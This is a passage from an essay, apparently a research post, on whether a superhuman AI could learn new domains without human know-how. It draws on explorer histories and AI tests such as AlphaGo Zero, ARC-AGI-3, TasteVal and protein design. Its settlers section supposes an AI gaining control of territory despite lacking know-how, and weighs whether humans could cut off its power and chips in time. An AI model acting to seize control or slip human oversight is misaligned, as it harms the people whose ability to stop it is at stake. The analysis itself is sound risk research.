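The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, makes a similar objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A few video frames might show that the apple is a solid object and accelerates steadily, but not that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against such an attraction. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on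 them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts to measure such a tiny force. More video of falling apples would hardly help, because the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing to the ones before it.

This refutes the claim that the AI could pick out the right theory as likely. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim, that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration and perhaps not the leading one. But a list of possible theories is little help to someone who has to act on one of them. titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more evidence than a few frames.

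The people in the story also differ greatly from lost explorers, because they are a whole civilisation with centuries of mathematics and physics, and they have ten years to study each picture. Before they act in the senders' world, they get onto its internet and read its physics papers. They learn more from these papers than the senders had learned from their own experiments. The story makes a case that great intelligence could learn much more from a little data, but its heroes still depend on knowledge inherited from their own civilisation and from the senders.

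### What an AI could already have read

An AI that had learned from human writing would start with much of the know-how that Franklin's men lacked. It could have read Boyd and colleagues' step-by-step account of seal hunting, and it would know the chemistry of nardoo, which Wills did not.

Grace starts from much the same premise as Levy but draws a more hopeful lesson for AI. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries, most of which an AI could learn by reading. Grace's best guess is that AIs would be better than humans at extracting information from this shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

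An AI could read every account of Cooper Creek without learning which step in preparing nardoo protected the Yandruwandha, because no study has tested this. It could work out which comparisons to make, but somebody would still have to prepare the flour and measure the remaining enzyme.

For an AI that has read widely, the lost-explorer argument therefore applies only to what people have not discovered or have not written down. It applies more fully to an AI that starts without human knowledge. The next step in assessing that case is to look at how such systems have performed.

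### Skills nobody wrote down

Levy notes in a footnote that philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something always consists of knowing facts. If it does not, an AI could read every book and still lack the unwritten skills that are part of human culture, though Levy adds that it might acquire them if it had a suitable body. Grace makes a related point that a factory's owner can benefit from all the work its builders put into it without being able to explain that work.

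Amundsen's crew had this difficulty with snow. Even after Teraiu's lessons, they were never really good at finding the right kind for a hut. Amundsen's account describes how the builders looked for it, but readers can't learn the feel of good snow from a book.

Reed thinks most economically useful skills are like this. Text usually describes a task without recording how somebody did it, so an AI that learns from text is like a chess program that studies commentary instead of games. Computer code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work. Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because some of the necessary data, such as how customers will respond to a new product, do not exist until somebody offers the product. He expects AIs to get good at most work only by doing it in the real economy, which would be slow and expensive.

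Companies are already trying to give AI models artificial practice. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. This works best when the task takes place on a computer and a program can check the result. Convincing environments are harder to build for skills such as coping with snow or dealing with a suspicious stranger.

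People disagree about how much a lack of local know-how will hold AI back. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of data would not stop AI from rapidly improving itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he spent the previous year and a half arguing that weak learning abilities made models less productive. The need for unwritten skills may slow a superhuman AI in some kinds of work, but the AI may still be able to learn those skills.

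### Copies, parallel trials and bodies

Griffiths argues that humans learn the way they do because each person has limited time, one brain, and no way to transfer its contents directly to anyone else. Teaching, language and cumulative culture are ways of coping with these limits, which machines need not share.

Copying an AI removes the need to teach each learner separately. If Teraiu had taught one machine to build a snow house, any number of identical machines could have had the skill the same day. Copies also protect against the kind of loss the Polar Inuit suffered when their older kayak makers died, because a skill stored in many places survives the loss of any one of them.

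Many copies could also run trials in parallel and pool the results, which would help most if they tried different things. People playing the totem game alone tended to try the same few first moves, and copies of one system might be even more repetitive unless somebody made them vary. More copies would provide more thinking, but each physical trial would still need its own materials and equipment.

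Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not matter much to an intelligent system that can send what it has learned to another copy. Such a system could lose one body after another and keep the lessons, as long as the data got back. For Burke's party, though, each failed experiment used up strength they needed for the next.

Much of the know-how in the explorer cases also concerned keeping a human body warm and fed. In the interview with Patel, Henrich jokes that the camels survived the "lost European explorer challenge", because central Australia now has many feral camels. They live there without human reasoning or culture because their bodies suit the place. Likewise, a machine that runs on electricity doesn't need to know how to cook nardoo safely. It needs power, cooling, spare parts and somebody or something to do repairs, and the explorers' deaths don't show how hard those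 would be to secure.

### Delays that thinking cannot shorten

Some experiments take a long time however quickly the experimenter thinks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare such experiments to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. Faster thinking would help even less in testing for a slow poison, because nearly all the time is spent waiting to see who falls ill.

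Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better reasoner can often avoid waiting for slow tests. It might find the answer in old data, devise a quicker test, or run many easy tests at once. It might also prepare for all its best guesses without finding out which is right. Someone who suspected that nardoo was poisonous could have washed it, baked it thoroughly and eaten it with fish, without knowing which precaution mattered. That would have taken more work but no trials. Wills never had that suspicion, though, and the precautions might not have been enough.

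Their best example of old data is the orbit of Mercury, which did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy before anyone made new observations to test it. titotal uses the same orbit to show how much evidence the theory needed, since astronomers found the discrepancy only by making very precise measurements over a long period. Both points are right, because Einstein could explain the orbit without waiting for new measurements only because earlier astronomers had recorded theirs. A superhuman AI with access to those records would have the same advantage, but one without them would have to start collecting measurements.

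### The lands where the explorers died

Burke and Franklin failed to live off the land at Cooper Creek and King William Island, but people of European descent soon controlled both places. Settlers set up cattle stations along Cooper Creek in the 1870s, and Britain transferred its claims to the Arctic islands to Canada in 1880. Few of the newcomers could have lived there as the Yandruwandha or the Netsilik did.

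The settlers at Cooper Creek did not need to know how to live there unaided, because they brought cattle, flour and guns and could send for more. Local know-how let the Yandruwandha live through long droughts, but it did not stop settlers from taking their land. A group can therefore gain control of a place without such knowledge, and an AI might likewise gain control while lacking much of what people know.

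Newspapers around the world reported the explorers' failures, but the publicity did not protect the people who lived where the expeditions went. The parties that searched for Burke and Franklin explored much of the surrounding country, which made later expeditions easier. The argument in *Limits to Learning* depends on an AI's early failures being visible, but visible failures help only if the people who see them understand the danger and can stop the next attempt.

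The settlers were no more intelligent than the people they displaced, so this history does not show that intelligence beats know-how. The settlers' advantages came largely from cumulative culture that had developed elsewhere. Henrich describes the spread of the Inuit in similar terms. They moved east from northern Alaska with boats, dog sleds and bows, and eventually exterminated the Dorset, who already lived in the Arctic. The Dorset had no bows by then, and Henrich thinks they had probably lost technology as their groups spread out and lost contact with one another.

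In both cases, a larger and better-connected body of know-how overcame a local one. Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs able to share everything they learn might come to see humans much as we see the isolated people of Tasmania. Henrich found the possibilities interesting but said he had no strong opinions. The comparison would fit only if AIs built up more useful knowledge than humans have. They could start by copying ours.

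The settlers could rely on farms, ports and factories that their own people ran, so the Yandruwandha could not cut off their supplies at the source. An AI would depend, at least at first, on power stations and chip factories that humans run. People could cut off its power and chips as long as they still controlled those facilities and recognised the danger in time. Grace points out that humans can also decide what rights and positions to give an AI.

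## Tests of AI systems without human know-how

Nobody could take away a Netsilik family's know-how, or make Franklin's officers far more intelligent, to see what difference it made. Researchers can come closer to such experiments with AI systems, because they choose what a system learns from and can compare stronger models with weaker ones. But they have removed human examples completely only in narrow areas such as board games. In the other tests described here, the systems started with a great deal of human knowledge and then faced something that knowledge did not cover.

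### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo, first learned from records of expert play and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself (self-play). For any position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated.

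The program and its opponent both began by playing at random. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) explains that an untrained program that played a grandmaster would never win, so it would get no sign of which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is always about equally good.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against the strongest earlier version. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the opening sequences human experts use, and later replaced some of them with others. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that people teach to beginners.

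AlphaGo Zero had no inherited know-how and did better than systems that had it, but it needed 4.9 million games of practice. A person who played ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that trial and error can replace human experience when trials are very easy to run, but not that a clever system needs only a few of them.

DeepMind still gave the program the rules, the scoring method and a learning procedure that people had designed. The rules were especially important because they made a perfect simulator possible. A computer can use them to work out exactly how any move changes the board and who has won at the end. Nobody could have simulated a diet of nardoo in 1861, because the simulator would have needed the facts about thiamine that the explorers lacked.

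Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. He slowly encircled one of the Go program's groups of stones, a plan that another computer program had found. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that as players improve at a game of this kind, they use a narrower range of strategies and encounter less that is new.

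### Models that write their own exercises

Self-play needs a game, but a language model can do something similar by setting itself problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short programs and turn them into puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted some examples. A computer then ran the code to check the answer.

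The model earned one reward for solving puzzles and another for writing useful ones. The reward for writing a puzzle was 1 − *s*, where *s* was the fraction of attempts on which the model solved it, but a puzzle it always or never solved earned nothing. A puzzle solved on two of eight attempts therefore earned 0.75. This encouraged the model to write puzzles that were hard but possible, much as self-play supplies opponents of the right strength.

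One version with seven billion parameters improved by about ten percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests. It slightly outscored similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people had designed the programming language. Running the programs also provided a reliable check on the model's answers, because a program's output doesn't depend on the model's prediction. The method is riskier without such a check. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that a model trained naively on its own output tends to lose the rarer kinds of examples, which leaves it less to learn from.

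### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games from the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games draw only on very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, and people can solve all of them.

AI systems could hardly play these games in early 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

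The models improved greatly, but the way of testing them also changed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported a much better result for GPT-5.6 with a newer interface and two extra settings. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that any customer could use, but ruled out software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

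ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it reached 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier moves. Much of its success therefore depended on keeping what it had already worked out.

Astra also needed less experience than most people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted their moves. Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only players who finished the level, which probably makes it harder to beat. But Astra kept precise notes in its own shorthand, while the human players had no scratch pad.

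In a separate setup, Astra could also write and run code. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for fighting, and then modelled the patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

This is strong evidence that good reasoning can reduce trial and error. The specific rules were new to Astra, but it had learned from human writing and code, which include a lot about games and puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 also offers favorable conditions for learning. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a fixed goal, and the designers had checked that people could reach it. A hunter at a seal's breathing hole doesn't get such clear feedback.

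### Text from before a set date

Another test is to train a language model only on old text and see whether it can work out something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested cutting off the text at 1911 and asking the model to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that this could work for every discovery. They argue that a system trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment could not predict its result. In this experiment, particles pass through two narrow openings and build up a striped pattern, as waves do. This claim is too strong, because Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that electrons behave as waves, about three years before experiments confirmed it. He could do so because other experiments had already shown that light has properties of both waves and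 particles. A prediction can come before the decisive experiment, but it still needs some relevant evidence.

In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released *talkie*, a language model with 13 billion adjustable values, trained on English text published before 1931. They gave it a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new programs. It solved far fewer problems than a similar model trained on modern web pages, and most of the programs it got right were very simple. In one case, they gave it a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

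That is a small but real step beyond the old text. The model still had centuries of writing about mathematics and codes to draw on, and the examples showed it what Python looks like. Its many failures are weak evidence about superhuman AI, because it was much smaller than the leading models and had far less text to learn from. Dating the text was also difficult, and the model had picked up a few facts about events after 1930. If such a model did produce a later theory, researchers would first have to rule out that the theory had appeared in its training text.

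Giving a model only literature published before a cut-off date is easier than retraining it. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six current language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models often chose the same broad directions as the scientists but were much worse at matching their concrete approaches. This is limited evidence about discovery, because an idea that nobody published in 2026 could still be right.

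### How many experiments a model needs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure how much less experimenting a better reasoner needs. It contains eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip.

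They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, though with so few problems the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months.

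Part of the gain may come from predicting results without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave several models descriptions of experiments and earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict the scores. The models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. Reasoning can therefore replace some experiments in this field, but the models still have to run many.

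More thinking between experiments also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the difference could be due to chance. It also made more numerical predictions in advance and searched more widely through published research, so some of the benefit may have come from inherited knowledge.

Inherited knowledge was important throughout. The models had internet access, and Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. Some followed an existing recipe and others combined published techniques or changed one, but none contained a new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The soap and mortar that François Raynal made on the Auckland Islands were new in the same limited way.

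The experts kept one advantage in judging whether an improvement was real. The best of them first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This is a serious weakness when results are unreliable, as when badly prepared food makes people ill only some of the time.

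The problems also gave unusually clear feedback, since scoring a submission typically took less than ten minutes. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, these drops could be chance, and the experts, unlike the models, had been able to see their scores. Still, one might expect a fall of about half when a researcher has to invent a way to measure progress. Opus 5.0 invented one in nearly every run, often using public data that people had collected.

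### Proteins made in a laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models had designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding to all five targets. A protein binds when it sticks to a particular place on another molecule, which is how many drugs begin to work.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of very small proteins. The company Onava made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 18 of the successes were for one target and only one was for another. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a success rate of 19%, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026).

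A success rate of one design in nine is good for a laboratory that can test hundreds. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of success, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. For the hardest target, the rate was probably below 2%, assuming the designs were spread evenly among the targets, and a 90% chance would require nearly 150 designs. A laboratory can test that many side by side, but a hungry man can't test unfamiliar foods that way.

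GPT-6.2 relied on human knowledge and specialised programs. It was given the three-dimensional structures of the targets, which scientists had spent decades learning to determine. One program chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others selected which designs to make. These programs had learned from proteins that people had studied in laboratories. When OpenAI's best internal model predicted a protein's structure from its sequence alone, it scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialised program scored 0.93.

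The models did much better in another test, where they started with existing antibodies, proteins that already bound their targets, and redesigned parts of them. In one group 128 of 182 designs bound (70%), and in another 179 of 272 did (66%). The targets and tasks differed between the tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the earlier contrast between improving a bow and inventing one.

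### Whether groups of agents build up know-how

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which AI agents can die but leave writing behind. The agents move around a grid, eat food to gain energy, send messages, steal from one another and reproduce. Each can see only a small area and carries a short note to itself from one step to the next. An agent dies when its energy or lifespan runs out.

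The agents run on language models that do not change during the simulation, so lasting improvement has to come from outside the models. It comes mainly from "artifacts", texts that agents leave on the grid for others to read, copy, edit or destroy. One run produced a simple case of agents using know-how that another agent had discovered. An agent left markers along a path, and others later used them to find their way and gather food.

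Other texts grew more elaborate. In one line of artifacts, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed master plan that used other agents' maps of food. Some agents wrote orders for everybody to report to a command centre, and others answered with manifestos for independence. *TerraLingua* calls these branching lines consistent with cumulative culture.

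The path markers are better evidence of this than the master plan, because a modern language model, trained on many human plans and manifestos, can write a detailed plan for sharing food in a single attempt. A separate AI also inferred which artifacts descended from which, and it could mistake patterns common in the language model's output for inheritance. A more convincing test would put new agents into the same landscape with and without the old texts. If those with the texts lived much longer, and the advantage kept growing over many generations, the group would be building up local know-how of its own.

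### How soon a mistake shows

The table orders these tests roughly from the fastest and cheapest feedback to the slowest. It omits models trained on old text because a model that only answers questions about a later discovery gets no feedback from the world.

| Test | Human knowledge still present | When the result arrives | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Training on human text and code | When the program runs | A little computing time |
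| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, scoring, learning method | At the end of a simulated game | A little computing time |
| ARC-AGI-3 | General training | After each move | Extra moves |
| TerraLingua | General training | After each step, but later for a plan | Lost energy, sometimes death |
| TasteVal | General training, internet, usually a clear score | After a training run and scoring | Part of a 40-hour budget |
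| Protein design | General training, known structures, specialised programs | After a laboratory makes and tests the protein | Materials and laboratory time |

AI systems that learned without human examples did best on tasks where they could make millions of attempts. On tasks where each attempt took longer, systems relied more on existing human knowledge. This partly reflects what researchers chose to test, since they are unlikely to spend months in the laboratory testing a system built without any knowledge of biology.

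The explorers had to learn about an unfamiliar place while their food ran out, and a mistake could kill them. ARC-AGI-3 also has unfamiliar rules, but it lacks the danger and the delay before a mistake takes effect. The agents in TerraLingua can starve, but their food gives them energy as soon as they reach it, so they never encounter anything like a slow poison.

TasteVal with the scores hidden is closer to the explorers' situation, because the model has few trials and must judge its own progress. As an illustration, if its best result, a 2.3-fold speedup, applied to the five-step poisonous root, where a lone cook needs 20 weeks to learn which steps are necessary, the work would still take almost nine weeks. That is longer than Wills lived after finding nardoo.

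Protein design is the only one of these tests in which nature determined the result, but it measured something that researchers can observe in a laboratory fairly soon. It takes much longer to establish whether a protein does anything useful in the body or slowly harms it, and a quick test would not have revealed the harm from nardoo either. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on toxicity.
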